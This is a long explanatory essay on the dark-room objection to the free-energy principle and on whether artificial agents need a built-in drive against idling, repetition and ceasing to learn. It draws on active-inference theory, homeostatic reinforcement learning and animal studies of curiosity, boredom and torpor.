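# Do artificial agents need a built-in drive against stagnation?

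## The dark-room problem and what it asks of machines

The dark-room problem is an objection to theories that living things act to keep their sensations predictable. If that were an animal's only goal, it should find a dark, quiet corner and stay there until it starved, but animals mostly don't. The usual explanation is that evolution gave each species expectations and needs that a dark room cannot meet. Artificial agents have no such evolutionary history, so for them the objection becomes a practical question of whether they will keep acting and learning on their own or whether their designers must build in a drive to do so.

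An agent here is anything that receives observations and can act on its surroundings, such as a bacterium, a person, or a program playing a video game. Its model is a set of probabilities over what it may observe, and its prior is those probabilities before the evidence comes in. Surprise, in the technical sense, measures how improbable an observation was under the model. For an observation *o* and a model *m*, it is $-\log_2 p(o \mid m)$, measured in bits. An event with probability one has a surprise of zero bits, an event with probability one half has one bit, and an event with probability one quarter has two.

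Surprise in bits measures how improbable an observation is under a model, and it can be low even when people feel surprised. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) borrows an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. When a magician smuggles an elephant onto the stage, the audience gasps, but the surprise in bits is low because strange appearances are quite probable at a magic show. Similarly, saying that an agent "expects" light means only that its model gives light a high probability.

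An agent usually cannot calculate its own surprise, because it would have to add up the probability of the observation over every possible cause. Karl Friston, the London neuroscientist whose free-energy principle is the main target of the dark-room objection, gets round this with a bound. The agent holds an approximate belief *q* about the hidden causes *s* of what it observes, and its free energy is

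$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o, m)\big] - \log_2 p(o \mid m)$$

The second part is the surprise. The first part, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximate belief lies from the belief that exact reasoning would give. It is never negative, so free energy can never fall below surprise. If the surprise is 1.585 bits and the divergence is 0.3 bits, the free energy is 1.885 bits. Better perception can reduce that only to 1.585 bits. To reduce it further, the agent has to act to change what it observes, or change its model. The informatics researcher Chris Thornton had asked what the extra concept was for, and Friston (2010) replied in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* that an agent can measure its free energy but not its surprise.

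Most artificial agents instead use reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a number, the reward, after its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designer decides what counts as success by choosing the reward. Active inference, the theory of action that Friston and others derive from the free-energy principle, has no separate reward and puts preferences into the prior. An animal that needs warmth has a model on which being warm is probable, so cold is surprising, and the animal moves to get rid of the surprise. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same name, Lundh (2026) objects to attributing such beliefs to bacteria. His objection to the word "beliefs" is reasonable, but the mathematics requires only the probabilities.

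### The objection and the reply

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) report in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that when friends and colleagues first encounter the free-energy principle, they invariably object that it implies they should close their eyes or head for a dark room. The researchers reply that this fairly describes going to bed, but that nobody can do it for long because thirst and low blood sugar soon bring surprises.

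Sims presents the objection as a reduction to absurdity. Any stimulus is a change from the agent's current state and so at least slightly surprising. If all action serves to minimise surprise, the ideal agent would look for a place with no stimuli. That place would also have no food or mates, so the agent's line would die out. Since living things still exist, something other than minimising surprise must drive at least some of what they do. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Lundh quotes, has recently drawn the same conclusion.

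The standard reply denies the step about stimuli. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents it in a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark), who do not end up agreeing. Thornton opens with a dilemma about surprise, which depends on how an agent assigns probabilities. If the theory allows any assignment, the dark room stops being a problem, but the theory now seems true by definition. If the theory only allows probabilities taken straight from the frequencies of raw sensory data, it has real content but predicts that agents will behave very stupidly, by shutting out their senses or walking to the dullest place within reach.

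Friston accepts the first option and denies that it is empty. He argues that surprise exists only relative to a model, and that the objection confuses the variability of the sensory signal taken alone, *H*(*s*), with the average surprise of that signal for a particular agent, *H*(*s*|*m*). A dark room makes *H*(*s*) very low, but it makes *H*(*s*|*m*) low only for an agent that evolution or development has fitted to live there, such as a troglophile, an animal adapted to caves. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment will find the dark room surprising and leave as soon as it can.

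### The same room for different models

Some arithmetic shows the strengths and limits of this reply. Suppose three agents each observe either light or darkness at every time step. The first learned its model in the room and gives darkness a probability of 0.99. The second expects light two thirds of the time. The third expects change, and gives a probability of 0.9 to the opposite of whatever it has just observed. The table gives the average surprise in bits per step.

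| The agent's model | Constant darkness | Constant light | Switching at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness has probability 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 3.329 |
| Light has probability 2/3 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 1.085 |
| A change has probability 0.9 | 3.322 | 3.322 | 0.152 |

The agent that learned its model in the room experiences almost no surprise by staying, so it has no reason to leave. The agent that expects light experiences 1.585 bits of surprise at every step in the dark, and leaving would reduce that by one bit per step. The reply works so far, because the room and its monotonous signal are the same for both agents and only the prior differs.

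But the light-loving agent minimizes its surprise by finding a lamp and staying under it forever, at 0.585 bits per step. Under its model, a third of all steps should be dark, but dividing its time in those proportions would raise its average surprise to about 0.918 bits per step, so it never goes back to the dark. The prior moves the agent from one constant state to another and then does nothing to keep it active.

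To keep the agent moving, its model has to predict movement. Friston says in the conversation that an agent that has to survive in a changing world needs a model that itself wanders through different sensory states. The bottom row of the table is a crude version of such a model. It rules out sitting still in either condition, but an agent following it would flick a switch on and off forever.

The table assumes that the agents' models stay fixed, but an agent that learns can come to expect the dark. Suppose the agent that expects light learns by counting, starting as if it had already observed two steps of light and one of darkness. If it is shut in the dark, every dark step makes the next one more probable. After 197 of them, its model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, and if someone then opens the door, it has no reason to leave. Its total surprise over those steps is about 14 bits,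 compared with about 312 for an agent whose prior stayed fixed. A prior that experience can change therefore protects the agent only for a while. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by assuming that the priors that encode an agent's goals are fixed and do not depend on sensory input.

The same paper distinguishes two questions that the 2012 reply blurs: why an agent does not seek out an impoverished environment, and why it actively explores new states. A prior against darkness answers only the first, as the example of the agent under the lamp shows. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues against two recent critics that minimising the surprise an agent expects in the future can also explain exploration, but this is disputed.

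Thornton is still not satisfied at the end of the conversation. If we can always credit an animal with whatever prior fits its behaviour, then every behaviour confirms the theory. Clark concedes part of this in his closing summary, where he says that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, but that we now need to explain how we became such creatures. That is a real problem for a theory of animals. An engineer can read the theory as a specification for a surprise-minimising agent, but somebody has to supply the prior that determines how the agent behaves.

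### Where a machine's prior comes from

Writing with Friston and Clark, Thornton illustrates this gap with a thought experiment about four camera robots, MIN1 to MIN4, whose job is to film a football match. All four minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. Each also has a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image.

MIN1 models light falling on solid objects. Pink is possible but unlikely under this model, so MIN1 moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob and crashes into a barrier. MIN2 takes its probabilities from the statistics of the image itself, so it predicts an image made of blobs and does nothing. MIN3 has a model on which untextured colour is improbable, so it roams the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, the least surprising thing it can point its camera at. MIN4 has a model of football, identifies the blob as a pink elephant standing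 on the pitch, and flees. None of them films the match, but all four behaviours are consistent with the principle of minimising surprise.

Friston replies that the robots' priors are not really free. Over many generations, or in the hands of a competent designer, the robot with the lowest average free energy for its environment would win. Clark objects that choosing the best robot requires specifying a job to assess it on and a period to average over, and he finds nothing in the theory that specifies either. Friston answers that the job is simply to keep free energy low over time, because agents that manage this last longer. That is at least plausible for an animal, since its survival depends on what it does. But a camera robot survives for as long as someone who wants footage pays to keep it, so Clark's objection matters more for machines than for animals.

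A designer can write in a prior that keeps an agent moving, as Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel did in a 2009 simulation. They placed an agent in an environment where everything comes to rest without action or outside forces. The agent's model predicted motion along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never settles and never exactly repeats. They gave this prediction very little uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.00034. When the agent sensed that it was not moving as predicted, the prior outweighed this evidence, and the agent acted to move itself along the predicted path. It kept to that path even when an outside force pushed it. With action switched off, the same force only made it drift around the resting point.

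So an agent need not stay still just because its environment does. In the demonstration, the agent moved because the modellers had built that tendency into it. Its model already contained the motion, so it had nothing to discover by moving.

The other usual source of a machine's expectations is training data, which poses nearly the opposite difficulty. A model fitted to data from a monotonous place will predict monotony, like the agent in the top row of the table. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and traced the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should carry accurate models of the world. The textbook that Lundh reviews contains a similar warning that an agent whose model merely mimicked the dynamics outside would drift along with them, so the model must also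 specify the conditions the agent needs to keep existing. Evolution built such conditions into animals, but training a machine to predict accurately does not by itself build them in.

*The Dark Datacenter Problem* (2023), a philosophy thesis from Radboud University, disputes the claim that artificial systems designed on the free-energy principle would be truly curious. Researchers at VERSES, a company that designs such systems, had made that claim. The thesis accepts that the principle makes humans curious, but attributes this to the human niche. People must act to survive and are very uncertain about which actions will keep them alive, so they benefit from finding out. Most artificial systems, it argues, do not need to act on their environment to survive. They therefore lack the uncertainty that makes people curious, and the principle gives them no reason to explore.

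Clark had already described the natural counterpart in 2012, a species that might best avoid decay by finding a dark but nutrient-rich place and staying there. We are not that species, but a program in a data centre is much closer to it because it receives power and cooling whatever it does.

The argument counts strongly against the idea that curiosity follows automatically from the free-energy principle. It gives much weaker grounds for predicting that artificial agents will lack curiosity, because survival is only one reason an agent might seek information. A robot that must find its own charging point has something like a body to look after. A program with a difficult task may have to explore to finish it, and developers discard systems that fail at their tasks, which is a kind of selection. But this selection favours exploration only where it improves whatever the developers measure.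 Once the agent has finished the task or found an adequate way of doing it, it is no longer under this pressure to find out more.

### Idling, repetition and ceasing to learn

An agent can stagnate by idling, by repeating itself, or by ceasing to learn, and a remedy for one form of stagnation may not fix another. The dark-room problem in its strict sense is idling, where the agent takes no action that changes anything. An agent that repeats itself does act, but always in the same way, usually the best way it has found so far. An agent has ceased to learn when it acts without any lasting change in what it knows or can do, however varied its actions look from outside.

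A single algorithm can produce either idling or repetition, depending on its environment. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built a nearly pure dark-room agent. It learns by reinforcement, and its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that its model gives to the state it has just reached, so more familiar states earn higher rewards. The model contains no evolved expectations. In the basic version, it starts afresh in each episode and is fitted to the states the agent has met so far. *SMiRL* notes that in a static world such an agent may find a trivial solution, which amounts to idling in one place.

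They therefore tested it in worlds that change even when the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the board fills up unless the player acts sensibly, so the only way to keep the board looking familiar is to place the pieces well and clear the rows. The agent learned to do this with no reward for playing the game. Its placements vary with the pieces, but each is meant to return the board to much the same state, and an agent that has mastered this has no incentive to try anything else. Such competent repetition is not always a fault. The same method taught a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, which we want a humanoid to keep doing.

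Another test world shows how small the difference between activity and idling can be. The agent starts in a maze, pursued by enemies, and must get through doors whose positions change each episode to reach a room the enemies cannot enter. It must accept more surprise early on to have less later. As far as the reward is concerned, the search for the doors serves only to get the agent to a room where nothing happens, though an onlooker might well take it for curiosity.

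Berseth and colleagues add that rewarding an agent for novelty, the usual alternative, has the opposite weakness. Where the surroundings change by themselves, the agent can find novelty just by watching. So neither seeking surprise nor avoiding it guarantees activity, and much depends on whether the surroundings force the agent to act.

The clearest case of ceasing to learn is a language model whose developer has frozen its weights, the numbers in which training stored its abilities. Such a model may stay busy and give varied answers, covering tax law and Tetris within the same minute. But unless someone gives it a memory or trains it again, it will be no more able after a thousand conversations than it was after the first. A prior against darkness or an expectation of change would not help, because the model itself is failing to change.

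*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes to address that directly with AI systems whose development is driven by curiosity, understood as learning progress, or the rate at which an agent's prediction errors are falling. The lamp, the switch and the tidy Tetris board would all stop producing this reward once the agent could predict them.

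## What keeps animals from idling, and when they idle

The standard reply to the dark-room objection is that evolution gets animals out of the room, but this explains little about how. Researchers have studied three things that can each get an animal moving: bodily needs that grow while it rests, an appetite for information, and boredom. But many animals spend much of the day doing almost nothing, which is evidence against the view that evolution simply ruled out idling.

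### Needs that grow during rest

A resting animal burns energy, so its condition changes even when nothing in the room does. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this fact into a reward that a learning algorithm can use. They describe the animal's internal state *H* as a list of variables, such as blood glucose and body temperature. Each variable has a set point *h*\*, the level that suits the body best. Their "drive" *D* is a number that measures how far the state lies from the set points, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

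$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents *m* and *n* control how steeply the drive grows. With a single variable and both exponents set to 1, the drive is the distance between the variable and its set point.

Suppose an agent's only variable is energy, with a set point of 100, and energy falls by 2 at every step. If the agent starts at 100 and rests, its energy drops to 98, the drive rises from 0 to 2, and the reward is −2. Each further step of rest brings another reward of −2. If energy did not fall on its own, resting at the set point would give a reward of 0, and any action that changed the agent's energy would move it away from the set point, so the agent would have no reason to act.

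Suppose the first agent now has food worth 10 units, which takes one step to eat. Energy still falls by 2 during that step, so eating raises it by 8. The table shows the reward for each choice at different energy levels.

| Energy now | Reward for resting | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | +2 | −8 |
| 102 | +2 | −8 |
| 100 | −2 | −8 |
| 98 | −2 | −4 |
| 96 | −2 | 0 |

The agent should rest until its energy falls to 96 and then eat, which takes it back to 104. Resting above the set point earns a reward because it brings energy down towards 100. The agent therefore repeats a cycle of one meal and four steps of rest. This keeps its average distance from the set point at 2.4, the lowest that any timing of meals can achieve. So a decaying need ends permanent idling, but this agent still rests four-fifths of the time, and once it knows where the food is, it has no reason to learn anything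 else.

The agent also has to discount the future, which means counting a reward for less the later it comes. Keramati and Gutkin show that, for any path that ends at the set point,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

where γ is the discount factor. The starting drive is fixed, so when γ is below 1, the agent collects the most reward by keeping its discounted distance from the set point as small as possible. When γ equals 1, the last term vanishes and only the start and end of the path matter. Leaving decay aside, an agent that is 10 units short then earns 10 whether it eats now or two steps later. With γ at 0.9, the later meal is worth only 8.1. Without discounting, the agent could put off eating for as long as it liked, provided it ate eventually, and a real animal might starve in the meantime.

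Keramati and Gutkin link this drive to surprise. If natural selection keeps a species near its set points, so that the probability of a state is proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$, then the drive equals the surprise of that state, apart from a constant and the base of the logarithm. This adds some detail to the evolved prior that the standard reply relies on. On this account, an animal leaves the dark room mainly because its body is drifting from its set points, which would give it the same reason to leave a bright room.

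One need can also reduce the value of relieving another. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, relieving 4 units of thirst is worth 8 to an animal with no other needs, but only about 1 to an animal that is also 10 units short of energy. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. More recently, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applied the theory to the craving for salt.

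Animals sometimes act before a need develops. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves before the alcohol could cool them. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn to do the same, because acting early keeps their temperature closer to the set point over the whole day.

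Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that animals seek relief from the need itself. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a drink or a meal will help, and bases the reward on that estimate. This would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. The explanation is plausible, but it means that something that tastes right can trigger the reward without meeting the need. When Keramati and Gutkin added a constant bonus for very tasty food to the reward, their simulated agent kept eating past its set point.

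Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge a more basic limit. Their theory covers only rewards that are tied to a regulatory system, and they say novelty may not be one of these. The theory may therefore not explain why a well-fed animal goes to look at something new.

### The pull of information

Animals also seek information that brings no physical benefit. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested this with two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and a few seconds later received either a large drink of water (about 0.9 or 1 ml, depending on the monkey) or a tiny one of 0.04 ml. The two sizes were equally likely whatever the monkey chose. One colour led to a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the other led to a symbol picked more or less at random.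 After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other close to 100%.

To test whether the symbol just helped the monkeys get ready to drink, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added a second symbol. It always showed the size of the drink for the last 1.5 seconds before the drink came, whichever colour the monkey had chosen. Both monkeys still preferred to find out at the first symbol. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices.

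The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons, which help the brain learn what is rewarding. These cells fired more when the prospects for water improved and when the informative target appeared. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one with each target, the informative target drew the higher firing rate about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. However, the researchers had selected these cells from 108 partly because they responded to water. The result shows that signals about water and information overlap in these cells, which may not be typical of dopamine neurons in general.

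The monkeys' preference for the informative symbol could reflect either curiosity or a drive to keep surprise low. The informative symbol brings one bit of surprise, since its two shapes are equally likely, and the water that follows brings none. The random symbol also brings one bit, but then the water brings another. An agent that only wanted to keep its surprise low would therefore choose as the monkeys did in both versions of the task. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka remark that the monkeys behaved as though uncertainty were unpleasant, although macaques in earlier studies had preferred a gamble to a fixed reward. *To know or not to know?*, a review of such experiments, reports that monkeys want the information more when the outcome is more uncertain, which also fits either explanation.

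The monkeys may not have valued the information itself. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a rival account by Iigaya and colleagues, in which animals savour a good outcome while they wait for it and dread a bad one, and a surprising announcement strengthens these feelings. On this account, the monkeys would want early news of a large drink because it makes the wait pleasant. The human brain recordings in the same paper fit both accounts. Whatever its source, the preference for early news can be strong. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* notes that birds, among other animals, appear willing to give up some reward for advance information.

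Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest why evolution might have favoured such a preference. Much of an animal's learning depends on cues that predict rewards, so an animal stuck in a place without them would learn slowly. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms also depend on these cues but assign no value to getting them, and one popular algorithm avoided advance information in the researchers' simulations. The experiment didn't test this evolutionary hypothesis. It also isn't very close to the dark room, because the monkeys were already expecting water. It therefore doesn't show whether a monkey that expects nothing would get up and look for information. Information about the size of the next drink also becomes useless within seconds, so a monkey can seek it hundreds of times without learning anything that lasts.

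An interest in new things for their own sake is closer to what would get an animal out of the room. Mice clearly have this interest. In a common test, an experimenter lets a mouse explore some objects and later puts a new object beside a familiar one. In *Neurophysiological correlates of object recognition in the dorsal subiculum*, mice spent an average of 45.0 seconds on the new object and 17.4 seconds on the familiar one.

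In *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) looked for the brain circuit that makes mice investigate new things. They recorded and manipulated inhibitory neurons in the medial zona incerta, a region beneath the thalamus, while mice chose freely between two unrewarded options or interacted with other mice. Ahmadlou says in Therapy Toronto's *Researchers examine brain mechanism of curiosity* that raising activity in the zona incerta made mice interact more with new objects and other mice, compared with familiar objects and food. Silencing the cells made their investigations shallower and shorter. In *A brain circuit for curiosity*, Ahmadlou describes a circuit in which the prelimbic cortex signals the start of exploration and the level of motivation adjusts that signal in the zona incerta.

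The zona incerta seems to matter in monkeys too. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues trained monkeys on a task where looking at a familiar image gave them the chance to see a new one, with no other reward. The monkeys took that chance, but did so less when the researchers inactivated the zona incerta. Many of the dopamine neurons they recorded did not regulate this behaviour. So an animal's interest in new things may depend on a system partly separate from the one that tracks rewards such as drinks.

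The main dispute is over what the zona incerta signals. *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior by inhibiting glutamatergic cuneiform neurons* (2024) reports that cells in its medial part are more active while male mice explore. But mice have to move to explore, and according to *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior*, neurons in the zona incerta respond to movement in general, not only during exploration. This is a good reason not to infer curiosity from the recordings. It is a weaker objection to the stimulation experiment, where the mice changed what they approached rather than just moving more. Even so, finding a circuit for novelty-seeking doesn't show how often novelty-seeking outweighs the benefits of staying put.

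New objects also become familiar once the mouse has investigated them, so in a closed room where nothing changes, the mouse will eventually run out of things to investigate.

### Boredom

Boredom might keep an animal from idling once its curiosity is satisfied. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished exploring to learn something specific from exploring to relieve boredom or get more stimulation. He thought the second kind had motives quite different from curiosity, as Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) note in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*. Curiosity about a particular question ends when the animal finds the answer, whereas a bored animal may settle for almost any stimulation.

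The best-known demonstration in people is *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014), which found across eleven studies that people typically did not enjoy spending 6 to 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think. In one study, participants could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock. All had felt a sample shock beforehand, and the researchers counted only those who had said they would pay to avoid another. During the 15 minutes, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

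The result is striking, but people often overstate it. Of the 42 men and women, 24 never pressed the button, so most preferred their own thoughts to a shock. Those who pressed it may have been curious about the shock or wondered whether it was as bad as they remembered. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) also objected that participants on average rated the time alone near the middle of the enjoyment scale, which is hardly evidence that they found it unbearable. At most, the study shows that a bare room makes some people willing to do something unpleasant for the sake of variety.

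Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental enrichment reduces signs of boredom in caged mink*, used behaviour to test for boredom, since animals cannot report it. A bored animal should take more interest in stimuli of every kind, including unpleasant ones. An apathetic animal should take less interest in all of them, and an animal that has lost the capacity for pleasure should lose interest mainly in the pleasant ones. They compared 16 mink from bare cages with 13 from larger, enriched ones, using ten stimuli that ranged from pleasant to aversive. The mink from bare cages showed more interest in all kinds of stimuli, as would be expected if they were bored.

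The sample was small, and stronger interest doesn't prove that the mink felt anything like human boredom. A mink that has had little stimulation might respond more to anything simply because it is unused to it. Still, among the mink in bare cages, those that spent the most waking time lying down showed the most interest in the stimuli. So boredom, if that is what it was, had not stopped these animals from idling. They lay still when they had little to do and responded eagerly when something arrived. Someone who saw them only without the stimuli could easily have taken them for contented dark-room animals.

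### Animals that do very little

Animals with plenty to do are also often inactive. Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, drew on published time budgets, which record how animals divide up their day, and found that many species spend large parts of it apparently doing nothing. A motionless animal may be digesting, keeping warm or watching for predators, and an observer can't always tell. Still, the pattern fits the energy example. Moving uses energy and can attract predators, so an animal that has eaten enough may gain more by staying where it is.

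Brains also seem to have mechanisms for stopping. In *Animal research deep dive*, Rozenbaum (2025) describes work at University College London that identified circuits that mice use to choose whether to persevere, explore alternatives or disengage. Disengaging can be sensible when neither the current option nor the alternatives are worth the effort.

Many ant workers stay inactive even when their colony has work to do. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, removed either the most active or the most inactive workers from colonies of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*. Colonies that lost active workers were as busy as before within a week, because previously inactive workers became active. Inactive workers, however, were not replaced even after two weeks. This supports the idea that idle workers are a reserve, but it doesn't show that selection produced them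 for that purpose. The lack of replacement also suggests that a colony can manage without them, at least for a while. Natural selection in ants depends mostly on how well the colony does, and a colony can do well with many idle members.

Torpor, in which an animal lowers its metabolism and often its body temperature, is the closest animals come to staying in the dark room. Arctic ground squirrels spend most of the year hibernating in burrows, almost exactly as the dark-room objection predicts, although they warm up every few weeks, which takes considerable energy. *Freeze avoidance in a mammal* (Barnes, 1989) reports core body temperatures as low as −2.9 °C in hibernating squirrels. They stay in their burrows because searching for food in an Arctic winter would use more energy than the food would provide.

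Torpor would also let the agent in the energy example rest for longer. If it could cut its energy use from 2 units a step to 0.1, a 10-unit meal would last 100 steps instead of 5, and it could rest for 99 of them. Its set point for energy would stay the same. An animal can thus respond to a decaying need by slowing the decay, as well as by finding food.

Animals have therefore evolved to stop resting when rest no longer benefits them, such as when their stomachs are empty, something new is within reach, or winter ends. They have not evolved to avoid rest altogether. The relevant difference from machines is that a program in a data centre does not suffer the harm from inactivity that sooner or later makes an animal stop resting.

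A designer could build in such a penalty for idling, and researchers have already given artificial agents homeostatic rewards, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. But an agent with an energy meter would settle into the cycle of meals and rest from the example above, and it would keep repeating that cycle once it had learned where to find food. To keep the agent learning after that, a designer would need to give it something closer to animals' interest in new things, and surroundings that keep supplying them.

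## Whether minimising surprise can itself produce curiosity

Some active inference researchers argue that a designer doesn't have to add an interest in new things, because any agent that minimises surprise over a long enough period will be curious anyway. In a short letter, Seth and colleagues reason that an agent's actions affect what it will observe later, so to avoid surprise next week it should find out now how its surroundings work. Leaving the dark room brings more surprise at first but less in the long run. If they are right, a designer only has to make the agent look far enough ahead.

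### Expected free energy

The argument relies on expected free energy, a score that an active-inference agent calculates for each plan it could follow. The agent favours plans with low scores. For a plan π and a single future step, the score is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s \mid o)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}}$$

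In the information term, *q*(*s*|π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state *s* if it follows plan π, before it observes the result, and *q*(*s*|*o*) is its belief after observing *o*. The divergence measures how much the observation would change the belief, and the 𝔼 averages this over the observations the agent expects. Because of the minus sign, a plan gets a lower score if the agent expects to learn more from it.

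In the preference term, the prior $\tilde p(o)$ encodes the agent's preferences by giving a high probability to the observations the agent should seek. In natural-log units (nats), an observation with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the score, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.303.

Suppose there is food behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a sign shows which. Reading the sign gives the agent ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. But the sign hangs in a cold corridor, and the agent's preference against going there adds a penalty of 0.3 nats. Reading the sign therefore scores 0.3 − 0.693 = −0.393, which is lower than the 0 for staying put, so the agent goes to read it. A second trip would provide no new information and would score 0.3, so the agent doesn't go again.

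The table adds signs that are sometimes wrong, assuming that each reading is independent of the last.

| What the agent knows and what the sign is like | Information gain | Score for reading it | Does the agent go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing; sign always right | 0.693 | −0.393 | Yes |
| Knows nothing; sign right 90% of the time | 0.368 | −0.068 | Yes |
| Knows nothing; sign right 80% of the time | 0.193 | +0.107 | No |
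| Has read the 90% sign once | 0.146 | +0.154 | No |
| Knows where the food is | 0 | +0.300 | No |

The agent reads the 90% sign once and stops, although it still has a one in ten chance of being wrong. A second reading would add too little information to justify the trip. The information term therefore makes the agent curious about a particular question only until the answer is good enough. If nobody ever moves the food, the agent never goes back to the sign.

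### The objection that priors can explain anything

Seth and colleagues wrote their letter in reply to *The Dark Room Problem*, in which Sun and Firestone (2020) doubt that minimising prediction error can explain motivation. Even appealing to hunger doesn't help, they say, because hunger is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that if he lay there with his eyes shut, his cognitive system could predict perfectly well that he would get hungrier and then die. The agent with the energy meter in the previous section ate because its reward penalised distance from a set point. An agent that only had to predict its energy would soon learn that it falls by 2 at every step, and could starve without much surprise.

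An agent can also remove a mismatch between a prediction and the world by changing either one. A thirsty agent that predicts it is drinking can find water or, often with less work, drop the prediction. A defender of the theory might answer that some predictions can't be revised, such as "I drink water when I'm thirsty". But thirsty people do go without water when they are fasting or know that it is unsafe, and they have to learn exceptions such as religious fasts.

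Sun and Firestone worry most about the 2012 reply that animals leave dark rooms because they don't expect to be in them. They compare it with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false or flexible enough to fit any behaviour, in which case they explain nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same is true of the claim that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

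Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the theory does limit which predictions lead to action. Each prediction has a precision, or level of confidence, and an agent tends to act on precise predictions and revise imprecise ones. Some predictions about the body are precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or the influence of parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social expectation temporarily outweighs the expectation of being fed. They also claim that the account is testable because, once researchers have specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

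This is a reasonable defence for animals, because biologists can study an animal's needs separately from the behaviour they want to explain. It is less useful to someone building a machine, who has to supply its initial expectations.

In their rejoinder *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip supplies the right electrolytes and a thermostat keeps the temperature perfect. The room meets every bodily expectation, so an agent that minimises surprise should be happy to stay, but people probably wouldn't. One could reply that people also expect to see their friends and go on hikes. Sun and Firestone argue that this reply relabels desires as predictions, because what the agent wants determines which predictions count as optimistic.

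They also describe someone who predicts they will drink too much tonight and takes less cash to prevent it. If predictions fulfil themselves through action, this prediction should make the person drink more. A defender of the theory could reply that the prediction is really "I'll drink too much or take steps to prevent it", but the theory would then need a way to determine which half the person acts on. In ordinary psychology, the person simply believes they will drink too much and wants not to.

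Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, attributes these problems to the theory's omission of desires, drives and reward signals. He also objects on practical grounds that an agent guided only by prediction errors may need many rounds of guessing and checking to identify what is in front of it. Even if this works well in the long run, it is too slow when a lion is approaching.

Baltieri and Buckley blame the problem on the belief that agents need accurate models of the world. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019), they argue that a model should instead describe the links between actions and sensations that matter to the agent, and should predict rewarding states even when the agent would not otherwise observe them. As an example of a model built on such simple links, they cite their earlier paper *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*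 (2017), which simulated an agent that moves towards light.

An agent of this kind can leave the dark room because its model is wrong about the dark in a useful way. But the proposal explains activity better than it explains curiosity. A model that only links light to movement has few hidden states to be uncertain about, so its information term would be small. Such an agent could easily find a lamp and stay there, like the one in the first section.

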